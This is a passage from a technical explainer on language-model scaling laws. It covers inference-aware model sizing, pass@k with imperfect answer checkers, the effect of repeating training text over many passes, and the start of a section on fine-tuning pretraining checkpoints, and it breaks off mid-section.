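3. The cheapest run with the same predicted loss splits the avoidable part almost evenly, into a size penalty of 0.105 and a token penalty of 0.100. That is a model of 33.8 billion parameters trained on 0.64 trillion tokens, at 1.31 × 10²³ FLOPs. The small model cost 5.5 times as much to train.
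4. Each served token takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs on the small model and 6.75 × 10¹⁰ on the large one, a saving of 5.15 × 10¹⁰.
5. The extra training was 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Dividing by the saving gives a break-even point of 11.4 trillion served tokens.

For a large company, 11.4 trillion tokens is very little. Alphabet reported in its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) that it was processing over 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, so 11.4 trillion is about six hours of its traffic, though any single model handles less. A developer whose model serves a billion tokens a day would take 31 years to serve that many.

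At the break-even volume, the 8-billion and 34-billion models need the same total compute, but a model between them in size needs far less. The table lists the model that needs the least total compute to reach a predicted loss of 2.022 at each of several volumes, with compute in units of 10²³ FLOPs.

| Served tokens | Cheapest model | Tokens per parameter | Its total compute | Total for 34 billion on 0.64 trillion | Total for 8 billion on 15 trillion |
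|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 billion parameters, 0.64 trillion tokens | 19 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| 1 trillion | 23.2 billion, 0.99 trillion | 43 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 11.4 trillion | 13.0 billion, 2.8 trillion | 213 | 5.1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 trillion | 8.7 billion, 9.9 trillion | 1,140 | 22.6 | 68.8 | 23.2 |
| 190 trillion | 8.0 billion, 15 trillion | 1,875 | 37.6 | 129.6 | 37.6 |

If cost is measured in operations, the Llama 3 recipe is the best choice only when the model serves about 190 trillion tokens. The formula also implies that no model with fewer than about 4.9 billion parameters can reach a loss of 2.022, even with unlimited training text.

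These figures are illustrative. The longest run in the 2022 grid used 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of Llama 3 8B's total, and Meta used different text and methods. With the unrounded constants from the 2022 study, the small model is only 2.5 times as expensive to train as the larger model it matches, yet the break-even point is 10 trillion tokens, close to the first estimate. The result is more sensitive to how well the formula holds for long runs. If the 8-billion-parameter model had a final loss of 2.04 instead of 2.022, it would match a cheaper model with 26.5 billion parameters, and the break-even point would rise to 17 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues' work suggests that errors in this direction are likely.

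Counting money has the opposite effect, and a larger one. With the chip prices and speeds that Sardana and colleagues assumed, the break-even point falls to a little under 1 trillion tokens, or about 3 billion requests. That result depends heavily on their assumption that chips run at 1% utilization while writing answers. A developer who serves many users at once can keep chips busier, and at 10% utilization the break-even point rises back to roughly 8 trillion tokens.

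### Forecasting demand

The developer has to choose N and D before anyone has used the model, so the calculation relies on a forecast of S, the lifetime demand. On the numbers above, a wrong forecast wastes a substantial but tolerable amount of compute. For example, a developer might expect to serve 11.4 trillion tokens and train the 13-billion-parameter model. If demand were 100 trillion tokens instead, total compute would be about 25% higher than with the best model for that volume, and if it were 1 trillion, the excess would be about 31%.

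Sardana and colleagues also assumed that demand is the same for models of any size with the same loss. They note that smaller models answer faster and may attract more use, which would favour them further. They set no limit on the supply of new training text, though the last row of their cost calculation requires 27 trillion tokens.

*Trading off compute in training and inference*, a 2023 analysis from the research group Epoch AI, considers training and inference compute together. Using the 2022 formula, it estimates that overtraining can cut the compute for each use by a factor of about 5 if training compute rises about 16 times. Beyond that, the savings are too small to justify the extra training. It also cites a comparison of two model families, Cerebras-GPT, which follows the Chinchilla ratio, and Pythia, whose small models were trained on much more text. Cerebras-GPT needs less total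 compute up to about 200 billion inferences, after which Pythia needs less.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer who wants to minimise total cost should spend similar amounts on training and inference. If training with ten times the compute produces a model of the same quality that costs a tenth as much to run, a developer spending 1 unit on training and 100 on inference can instead spend 10 on each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. More generally, if β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude on inference, training should take α / (α + β) of total spending. With the 2023 figures, α is 0.7 and β is 1.2, so training should take 37%.

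The worked example agrees near the middle of its range, where training makes up 42% of the lowest total cost at 11.4 trillion served tokens. At 190 trillion, training makes up only 19%, because the model is already close to the smallest size that can reach the target loss and longer training barely reduces the size needed. Epoch AI considers this the most likely way for its conclusion to fail. This situation may be common, since Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

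The calculations above are for dense models, whose running cost is proportional to their size. *Toward Inference-optimal Mixture-of-Expert Large Language Models* (2024) extends the scaling law to mixture-of-experts models by adding the number of experts as a variable, and argues that developers should weigh running costs when choosing that number.

### Several attempts at each question

The calculations so far are for one answer per question. A developer can also have a model answer the same question many times and keep the best answer, and the same budget covers more answers from a small model than from a large one. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, published in April 2026, works out how to train a model for this kind of use.

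Its measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model gets a question right with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, pass@27 is 75%.

The researchers set separate limits on training compute, 6ND, and on the compute for one question, 2Nk. At both limits, doubling the model size halves the number of training tokens and the number of attempts. The researchers then predicted pass@k in two ways.

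The first adds a term to the Chinchilla formula, which now predicts the negative logarithm of pass@k:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

The last term is the penalty for having only k attempts. At the best size, αA / N^α = βB / D^β + γG / k^γ. Increasing the model's size now reduces both the number of attempts and the amount of training text, so the best size is smaller than under the Chinchilla rule.

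The second predicts the success rate itself. It estimates the loss on a task with the Chinchilla formula, converts that loss into an average success rate with an S-shaped curve, and models how success rates vary between questions with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The beta distribution is needed because repeated attempts help least on the hardest questions. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them, but the measured rates for each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

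The researchers fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints, 85 from Porian and colleagues and 21 of their own. Both versions implied far more overtraining than the Chinchilla rule, the second more than the first. When fitted to only the 85 older checkpoints, the two versions mispredicted the new ones by 2.8% and 8.4%, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

They also compared real checkpoints on four published benchmarks and four sets of 1,000 short questions written by other AI models. Every model took 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train and was allowed 2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per question.

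| Task | Best overtrained model | Best model by the Chinchilla criterion |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| OpenBookQA | 1.4% (37 million) | 0.3% (901 million) |
| SciQ | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
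| Everyday cause and effect | 8.1% (37 million) | 1.4% (901 million) |
| Spatial reasoning | 6.0% (37 million) | 1.1% (901 million) |

The budgets explain much of the gap. The 37-million-parameter model gets 27 attempts and was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter. The 455-million model gets two attempts and was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, while the 901-million model gets one attempt and was trained on about 5.

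Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune, so the researchers also fine-tuned the checkpoints on three of the benchmarks, for six passes over each training set. This lowered the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters somewhat, but it was still well above the Chinchilla rule. When they trained on the answers only, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% on SciQ against 57.6%, a much narrower relative lead than before fine-tuning. It scored 2.6% against 0.38% on OpenBookQA, and 8.2% against 3.4% on ARC-Easy, where the relative lead had grown. This is a narrow form of post-training because the models trained on the same kind of question they were tested on, so it does not show how well they would learn to follow general instructions.

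### Recognising the right answer

A high pass@k helps only a user who can tell which attempt is right. Software can check a formal proof or a program with good tests, but none of the eight tasks allows such a check. For example, a LAMBADA passage doesn't show which of 27 guesses at its last word is correct. The researchers calculated pass@k from the probability each model gave to the known answer, without drawing or checking any attempts.

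Iyengar derived what happens with an imperfect checker. Suppose the user submits one of the attempts that the checker accepts, picked at random. The chance of success on a question is then

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

Here a is the chance that one attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted. As the number of attempts k grows, the chance of success rises toward a limit of a / s, the share of accepted answers that are right.

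That ceiling can reverse the choice of model. For example, a small model might be right 5% of the time and get 27 attempts, while a large one is right 30% of the time and gets two. This assumes that every question is equally hard and that the checker never rejects a right answer.

| | Small model, 27 attempts | Large model, 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 75% | 51% |
| Checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers | 48% | 50% |
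| Checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers | 34% | 49% |

The small model loses its whole advantage if the checker accepts one in twenty wrong answers, because the small model is usually wrong and so produces many more wrong answers that the checker could accept.

Experiments with real models show losses of this size. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) drew 32 attempts from a 1-billion-parameter base model on each of 512 grade-school word problems. A single attempt was right 21% of the time, and at least one of the 32 was right on 77% of the problems. Taking the most common answer, which needs no checker, gave 45.5% accuracy. Using a checker whose verdict was wrong 10% of the time gave 53%, and using one that was wrong 30% of the time gave 29%. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct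 on MATH. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000, but the accuracy of the best method of picking an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Epoch AI's 2023 analysis estimated how much training compute repeated attempts at a task can replace. When answers are easy to check, repeated attempts might reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000, while increasing the compute needed to run the model by a factor of a million. When answers are hard to check, they can reduce training compute by only a factor of 10, and running the model takes about 28 times as much compute. The first estimate rests on a long extrapolation from one set of coding results, and Epoch AI had low confidence in it.

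Low scores also weaken the comparison of checkpoints. On three of the four published benchmarks, the winning base model scored 1.4% or less. These are multiple-choice tests on which random guessing would get about a quarter right, but the models had to produce the text of the answer without seeing the options. Doubling a score from 0.07% to 0.14% is little evidence about which model to train. The results on LAMBADA and simple reasoning are more substantial. All the models also have under a billion parameters, while the forecasts extend to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 400,000 times the largest budget in the data.

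The paper's appendix incorrectly lists Llama 2 7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, at about 290 times the recommended ratio. The model was trained on about 290 tokens per parameter, which is about 14 times the recommended 20.

For larger models, the best evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, who gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct the same amount of inference compute per problem. At every amount they tested, the smaller model found a right answer to more problems on MATH and GSM8K, which are word problems with no automatic checker, and on MiniF2F, which asks for formal proofs that software can verify. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the 70-billion-parameter model almost always did better for the same compute, so a smaller model with many tries does not always win even when software can check every attempt. Meta trained both models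 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger one also took nearly nine times as much compute to train.

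## Experiments with repeated text: how many passes over the same corpus help

A developer who has used up the available text can keep training by repeating it. For up to about four passes, repeated text works almost as well as new text. After that the benefit fades, and with the usual training settings the loss on held-out text eventually rises. How soon it rises depends on the model's size relative to its corpus and on a training setting called weight decay. The experiments simulate the text shortage that some forecasters expect, but most use corpora thousands of times smaller than those used to train current models.

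### Counting repeated tokens as fresh ones

Most later work starts from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to about 9 billion parameters, on parts of the web corpus C4 for up to 1,500 passes. They repeated the whole corpus each time and shuffled it after each pass. Each smaller corpus was a subset of the larger ones, so that runs with different numbers of passes used the same kind of text.

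In one experiment they fixed the model size and the total number of tokens and varied how much of the text was distinct. The table gives the results for models of 2.8 billion parameters that processed 55 billion tokens in total. The score is an average over 19 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, and each row averages five models with different random seeds.

| Passes | Distinct tokens | Average score |
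|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 billion | 20.9 |
| 2 | 28 billion | 20.4 |
| 4 | 14 billion | 20.6 |
| 7 | 9 billion | 19.7 |
| 14 | 4 billion | 19.2 |
| 44 | 1.25 billion | 14.1 |

The differences up to four passes are about the size of the random variation between runs. Results were similar for the largest models. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens. The pattern also held on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus.

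Muennighoff and colleagues turned these results into a scaling law by replacing the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller number, the effective data.

1. The first pass over U distinct tokens counts as U tokens.
2. Each later pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If that fraction is δ, the second pass counts as (1 − δ)U, the third as (1 − δ)²U, and so on.
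3. Adding up the series, and using an approximation that holds when δ is small, gives

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Training on a corpus once and then repeating it R times is worth 1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)) passes of fresh text, where R* is a constant fitted to the runs. The fitted value was 15.39, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before. With four passes, R is 3 and the repeats add 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) = 2.73, for a total of 3.73. Eight passes are worth 6.6 and sixteen are worth 10.6. The total never exceeds 1 + R*, or 16.4.

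The shortfall has an even smaller effect on the loss, which depends only weakly on the number of tokens. With their exponent of 0.353, counting 3.73 passes instead of 4 raises the token-dependent part of the loss by 2.5%.

They discounted model size in the same way. For a given amount of distinct text, the compute-optimal size is about 0.051 parameters per token. Beyond that, each additional parameter counts for less, with a constant of 5.3 instead of the 15.4 used for repeated tokens. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model, four passes over 44 billion distinct tokens count as 166 billion fresh tokens, and the parameters count as 7.2 billion. The formula then predicts a loss about 0.7% higher than with fresh text, close to the 0.5% they measured. More than two-thirds of the predicted rise comes from discounting parameters rather than tokens.

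Because excess parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues argued that a developer short of text should train a smaller model for more passes than the Chinchilla formula suggests. Their example was Galactica, a science model of 120 billion parameters whose developers made 4.25 passes over 106 billion tokens and stopped after a small rise in held-out loss. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises at the start of new passes in their own runs, but these went away. By their formula, training a model of 40 billion parameters for 12.75 passes would have used the same compute better.

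They also tried replacing up to half of the natural-language text with Python code, which did not lower the average score on the 19 tasks. They suggest that a developer could double a corpus by adding code and then make four passes over the mixture, training on eight times as many tokens with little loss in quality. However, they cite an earlier study by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating just 0.1% of the training text 100 times clearly harmed the model.

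### How firm the constant is

Other researchers have also used the formula. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), for example, uses it to compare how much repeated text helps ordinary language models and diffusion models, which generate text by refining many tokens at once. But the value of 15.39 is far too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

Muennighoff and colleagues got very different constants from the same 182 runs when they changed the form of the equation. Without the discount on parameters, R* fell to 2.9. When they used the exact geometric series instead of the approximation, δ fell from 6% to about 1%, which corresponds to an R* of about 95, and the fit improved slightly. Excess parameters and repeated text both make a run worse, and the runs don't determine how much of the effect comes from each.

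In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) refitted the formula to the 2023 runs and to their own new runs on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. The table expresses each constant as a number of fresh passes.

| Fit | R* | 4 passes count as | 16 passes count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, as published | 15.4 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16.4 |
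| 2023, no discount on parameters | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 2023, exact geometric series | about 95 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, 2023 runs | 38.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 39.7 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, own runs | 7.8 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

Four passes are worth between 2.9 and 3.9 passes over fresh text in every row, and at least 3.5 in all but one. The ceiling ranges from 4 to 96. So a few passes are nearly as good as fresh text whichever constant is used, but the popular estimate that repetition stops helping after about 16 passes depends entirely on the constant.

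### When more passes make the model worse

The effective-data formula also cannot predict harm from extra passes, because its predicted loss only falls towards a floor. Some of the 2023 runs did get worse, including those with 44 passes, and in a few cases the loss rose and then fell again after hundreds of passes. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the runs that got worse out of the fit. They argued that predicting the rise has little practical use, because a developer would stop training before then.

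In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied the runs that the formula excludes, asking how good a model could become on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, a model of 300 million parameters improved for eight passes and then began to overfit, memorising passages instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. Larger models did not solve the problem, and the model of 1.4 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one of 600 million. The best loss with ordinary settings was 3.75.

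Their remedy was weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each update. Weights that many different passages keep pushing in the same direction grow back, while those that help only with a single memorised passage tend to fade. The proportion removed is the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, the usual setting of 0.1 shrinks the weights by 0.01% per update, and a setting of 3.2 shrinks them by 0.32%.

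Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of passes separately for each model size:

| Parameters | Best number of passes at the usual weight decay of 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best number of passes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

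For the two largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. With the best settings for each size, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, close to 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the number of parameters roughly halves the distance from 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The settings had to be tuned separately for each size, because reusing the smallest model's best weight decay or number of passes made the gains from size smaller or erratic.

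These models are much larger for their text than anyone would choose if fresh text were available. The largest has seven parameters for each distinct token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio. Training it for eight passes takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly 1,100 times as much as one pass with a 10-million-parameter model at the Chinchilla ratio.

### Several models on the same text

Kim and colleagues got further gains by training several models on the same text, each with different random starting weights and a different text order, and averaging their outputs. Three models of 300 million parameters together achieved a lower loss than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model. As the number of such models grew, the estimated limit was 3.34. It fell to 3.27 after they doubled the number of passes and halved the weight decay, since an ensemble can perform well even if its members overfit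 somewhat. When they let both the number of models and their size grow, the estimated limit was 3.17.

Of the three headline figures, only 3.75 is a measured loss. The 3.43 comes from a curve through four model sizes, and the 3.17 from a curve through the end points of other curves. The measured improvement is still large. The ordinary recipe would have needed nearly four times as much text to match the best ensemble actually trained, which had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

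On three benchmarks (PIQA, SciQ and ARC-Easy), the best ensemble outperformed the best model with ordinary settings by about 9% on average. The researchers chose their methods by held-out loss before running any benchmarks, so the test is fair, though the tasks are easy and suited to small models.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. To avoid this, researchers had the ensemble generate text and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model's loss was 3.36, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size with tuned weight decay, so it kept 83% of the gain from ensembling.

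One further experiment, closer to current practice, continued the training of Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already pretrained, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. The model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.3% to 34.5% after one pass with small batches, and to 35.8% with repeated passes. An ensemble of eight models with repeated passes scored 40.6%, slightly above the 39.2% that a single model scored after one pass over 73 billion tokens of similar text with the standard settings for that corpus. Repetition by itself added little here, and stronger weight decay did not help.

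### A penalty that grows with each pass

Lovelace and colleagues wanted a formula that described both the harm and the benefit of repeating data. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct FineWeb tokens. The repeated runs went up to 16 passes, but only for models of up to 500 million parameters and corpora of up to 800 million tokens. The team fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-pass runs, used it to predict the repeated runs as if every token were new, and studied the gap between the predictions and the results. For any given model and corpus, the gap grew faster than the number of repeats.

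Their simplest formula adds one term for this gap:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + P × R × N / U

D includes repeats, so a repeated token lowers the token penalty as much as a new one. The last term is the penalty for repetition, which rises with the number of repeats (R) and the number of parameters per distinct token (N / U). With the usual weight decay, P is 0.023. In a more flexible version with four fitted constants, the repetition penalty grows roughly as R^1.7 × N^1.3 / U^0.85.

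On the paper's own repeated runs, the effective-data formula accounted for 58% of the variation in loss, the one-constant penalty for 95% and the four-constant penalty for 99%. When refitted to the 2023 runs, which were not used to develop the penalties, the three accounted for 87%, 94% and 96%, so the penalties still fit better, but by much less.

The four-constant version makes it possible to follow the two effects pass by pass. The table applies it to 200 million distinct tokens.

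| Passes | Token penalty | Overfitting penalty, 250 million parameters | Predicted loss, 250 million | Predicted loss, 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 3.23 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 3.29 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 3.27 | 3.59 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 4.03 |

The loss is lowest at about eight passes for the smaller model and about four for the larger one. Using different training software and a different corpus of the same size, Kim and colleagues found almost the same numbers by direct search, with eight passes best for 300 million parameters and four for 600 million. The two groups therefore agree on where overfitting begins at the usual weight decay.

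Lovelace and colleagues also measured how weight decay changes the penalty. Raising the setting from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, and raising it to 3.0 cut P by a factor of 29. Switching to a more heavily filtered corpus changed P by only 5%. On a single pass, though, strong weight decay makes the loss worse at every compute budget. It helps only once a developer has enough compute to repeat the text many times. With 250 million distinct tokens, it began to help at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At three times that budget, the best model with a weight decay of 1.0 reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for 0.1.

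Strong weight decay also improved the fit of the effective-data formula, which then accounted for 95% of the variation in the repeated runs instead of 58%. This suggests that Muennighoff and colleagues' account of smoothly diminishing returns is about right only when training keeps overfitting in check.

### Larger models or more passes

A developer with a fixed corpus and extra compute can train a larger model or make more passes over the data. To compare these options, Lovelace and colleagues fitted three formulas to their own training runs, used each to choose the best model for a given compute budget, and trained all three models. The results below are for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The penalties and predicted losses come from their four-constant formula.

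| | Chinchilla formula, repeats treated as fresh | Effective-data formula | Overfitting-penalty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 700 million | 950 million | 2.2 billion |
| Passes | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Size penalty | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Token penalty | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Overfitting penalty | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Predicted loss | 3.05 | 2.98 | 2.92 |
| Measured loss | 3.02 | 2.96 | 2.88 |
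| Measured perplexity | 20.44 | 19.34 | 17.73 |

The largest model processes the fewest tokens, which increases its token penalty. It also overfits less, which roughly offsets that increase, so its greater size is a net gain. The same formula also did better than the effective-data formula at the two smaller budgets tested (22.90 vs. 23.91 and 18.48 vs. 18.65).

The benchmark results are less convincing. Lovelace and colleagues scored the models on 19 tasks by the average number of bits needed to encode the right answer, where lower is better. In the comparison above, the largest model scored 1.34 and the others scored 1.38 and 1.40. But when they trained another of their recommended models a second time, its score went from 1.30 to 1.36 while its perplexity hardly changed. The gaps between the models are therefore no larger than the difference between two training runs with the same setup.

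The recommendation reverses the 2023 advice to train a smaller model for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the conflict to how Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted the basic Chinchilla formula. They fitted it to points that Hoffmann and colleagues had published for C4, rather than to their own single-pass runs, and then added the two discounts to match their own results. The formula fitted badly because Hoffmann's group had tokenized the text differently and used different training software. It accounted for only 71% of the variation in the 2023 single-pass runs, where nothing was repeated and a Chinchilla formula should work well. Refitted to those runs, it accounted for 99%.

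The discount on parameters had been compensating for this error. The refit raised the discount's constant from 5.3 to about 3,300, which effectively removes the discount. The preferred model is then larger than the Chinchilla formula suggests, not smaller. This explanation is persuasive because it uses the 2023 group's own data and formula and changes only the starting point.

It also means the middle column of the table is not a trial of the 2023 advice as published. With the 2023 constants, the effective-data formula gives a model of about 280 million parameters and 24 passes for that budget, and nobody trained that model. The penalty formula predicts a loss of about 3.24 for it, much worse than any of the three in the table, although 24 passes is outside the range the formula was fitted to.

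Muennighoff and colleagues tested their advice once at a larger scale, with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. A model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula suggested finished with a lower loss than a model of the suggested size. This supports their advice only slightly. The penalty formula, fitted to the 2023 runs, predicts a loss difference of only about 0.003 between the two models, so a single pair of runs could easily have gone either way.

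The best model size and number of passes also depend on weight decay. With 250 million distinct tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best configuration by the penalty formula was 3 billion parameters and two passes at the usual weight decay, but 1 billion parameters and six passes at a stronger one. The stronger weight decay also gave the better model. So part of the apparent advantage of large models and few passes comes from using too little weight decay for repeated text. Lovelace and colleagues also used one learning rate for every model size. Kim and colleagues found that the best rate changes with size, so some models may have looked worse than they would have with a better rate.

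### A formula for both fresh and repeated text

In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Christopher Bryant and Hao Liu of the company Arena Physica proposed a single formula for fresh and repeated text. It first adds up three sources of difficulty:

h = a / N^α + b / D^β + c × N^γ / U^δ

The terms stand for a model that is too small, a run that is too short and a model that is too large for its distinct text. (The δ here is a new fitted exponent.) The formula then converts h into a loss:

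L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens it is ln 50,257, or about 10.8. When h is small, the loss is close to E plus a sum of penalties, as in the Chinchilla formula. When h is large, the loss levels off at L₀ instead of growing without limit.

Bryant and Liu fitted this and five rival formulas to nine sets of runs, five of them published language-model grids, then predicted held-out runs, either those with the most compute or those with the largest corpora. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. On the 2023 repeated-text runs with the most compute, its error was about 6% of the loss, compared with 8% for the effective-data formula. On Hoffmann and colleagues' single-pass runs, it was under 1%. Repeated training is still much harder to predict than fresh training, and a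 6% error is larger than most of the differences between the models compared above. One of the two exceptions was also on repeated text. For small models that Bryant and Liu trained on simple children's stories, the effective-data formula had less than half the error of theirs on the runs with the most compute.

Unlike Lovelace and colleagues, Bryant and Liu base their formula on the lowest held-out loss at any point in a run, reasoning that a developer would keep the best checkpoint. Their overfitting term therefore depends on the size of the model and the amount of distinct text but not on the number of passes, which means that extra parameters can increase the predicted loss but extra passes can't.

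Bryant and Liu calculated the best way to divide a fixed budget between buying text and training on it. When text is free, the best choice is a model with 5.2 billion parameters trained for one pass over 320 billion tokens. At prices they consider typical of licensed text, it is 1.2 billion parameters and 80 passes over 6.3 billion tokens. At the price of expert-written material, it is 210 million parameters and 1,250 passes over 860 million tokens. They chose the overfitting constants for illustration, so the results show only that more expensive text favors smaller models and more passes over less text. Even that trend depends on assuming that additional passes are harmless. At the usual weight decay, the runs of Kim and colleagues and of Lovelace and colleagues got worse long before 80 passes.

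### From billions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues checked their results on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Lovelace and colleagues repeated at most 800 million tokens in their main grid. Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 19,000 times the 800 million. The 2023 runs made four passes over 44 billion tokens, a corpus still about 340 times smaller than Llama 3 8B's.

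If overfitting depends mainly on parameters per distinct token, the small experiments are harsher than real training. Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters per distinct token, and the 8.7-billion-parameter model with four passes had about 0.2. Llama 3 8B has roughly 0.0005, and a 400-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would have 0.027. When Kim and colleagues enlarged the model and the corpus together, the best settings stayed at about 16 passes and a weight decay of 0.8, which gives some support to the view that this ratio is the main factor.

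Extrapolation is still a problem because the two versions of the overfitting penalty from Lovelace and colleagues both fit the small runs well but can give opposite results for large models. With four passes over 15 trillion tokens, the three extra passes lower the token penalty by about 0.005, or by 0.013 with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained from the Chinchilla data. For a model of 8 billion parameters, both versions give an overfitting penalty below 0.001, so repetition gives a small net gain. For a model of 400 billion parameters, the one-constant version gives a penalty of about 0.002, so repetition still helps, but the four-constant version gives about 0.045, so repetition hurts.

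The evidence is therefore strongest for small models with a great deal of text, where a few extra passes should be safe but bring little because the token penalty is already low. It is also good for narrow fields and for languages with little written material, where a corpus of a few hundred million or a few billion tokens is realistic. With a corpus that size, a developer who tunes the weight decay can expect clear gains from four to sixteen passes. The evidence is weakest for the largest models, where text is most likely to be the limit. In the 2023 runs, the most heavily repeated text at that end of the range was still under 100 billion tokens. All of these results describe base models before any post-training.

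## Fine-tuning saved checkpoints: the finding that longer pretraining can hurt

The main evidence for catastrophic overtraining comes from OLMo-1B. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned its checkpoints, the final one performed slightly worse than one from about three-quarters of the way through pretraining. They did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter model, but that model had trained on far fewer tokens per parameter.

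### Checkpoints, fine-tuning data and scores

The experiment used six published checkpoints from each of three open models:

| Model | Checkpoints, in trillions of tokens | Tokens per parameter, first to last |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1 | 41 to 3,100 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.08, 0.5, 1.9, 2.5, 3.1, 3.9 | 11 to 560 |
| LLM360-Amber, 7 billion parameters | 0.12, 0.31, 0.75, 0.94, 1.1, 1.3 | 17 to 190 |

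They fine-tuned each checkpoint in three ways. Anthropic-HH contains 180,000 instructions, each with one response that people preferred and one they rejected. Developers normally use it for preference training, but here the models only learned to imitate the preferred responses. TULU is a mixture of 490,000 instructions and responses, from which the researchers randomly sampled 200,000. LLaVA is a method for teaching a language model to answer questions about images. It first trains a connector between a vision model and the language model, then trains the whole system on instructions about pictures.

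The researchers scored the skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach separately from general ability. For instruction following they used AlpacaEval, in which a stronger model, here Llama 3 70B Instruct, compares two models' answers to the same instruction and picks the better one. The usual opponent is GPT-4, which would have beaten these small models almost every time, so the researchers replaced it with a model of the same design, fine-tuned on the same data at a fixed learning rate. A score of 50% means the tested model did as well as that opponent. Because the opponent changes, scores for different models or datasets are not comparable. For image skills they averaged the scores on five standard tests. For general ability they used common question sets such as ARC (school science), PIQA and HellaSwag, with five worked examples in each prompt.

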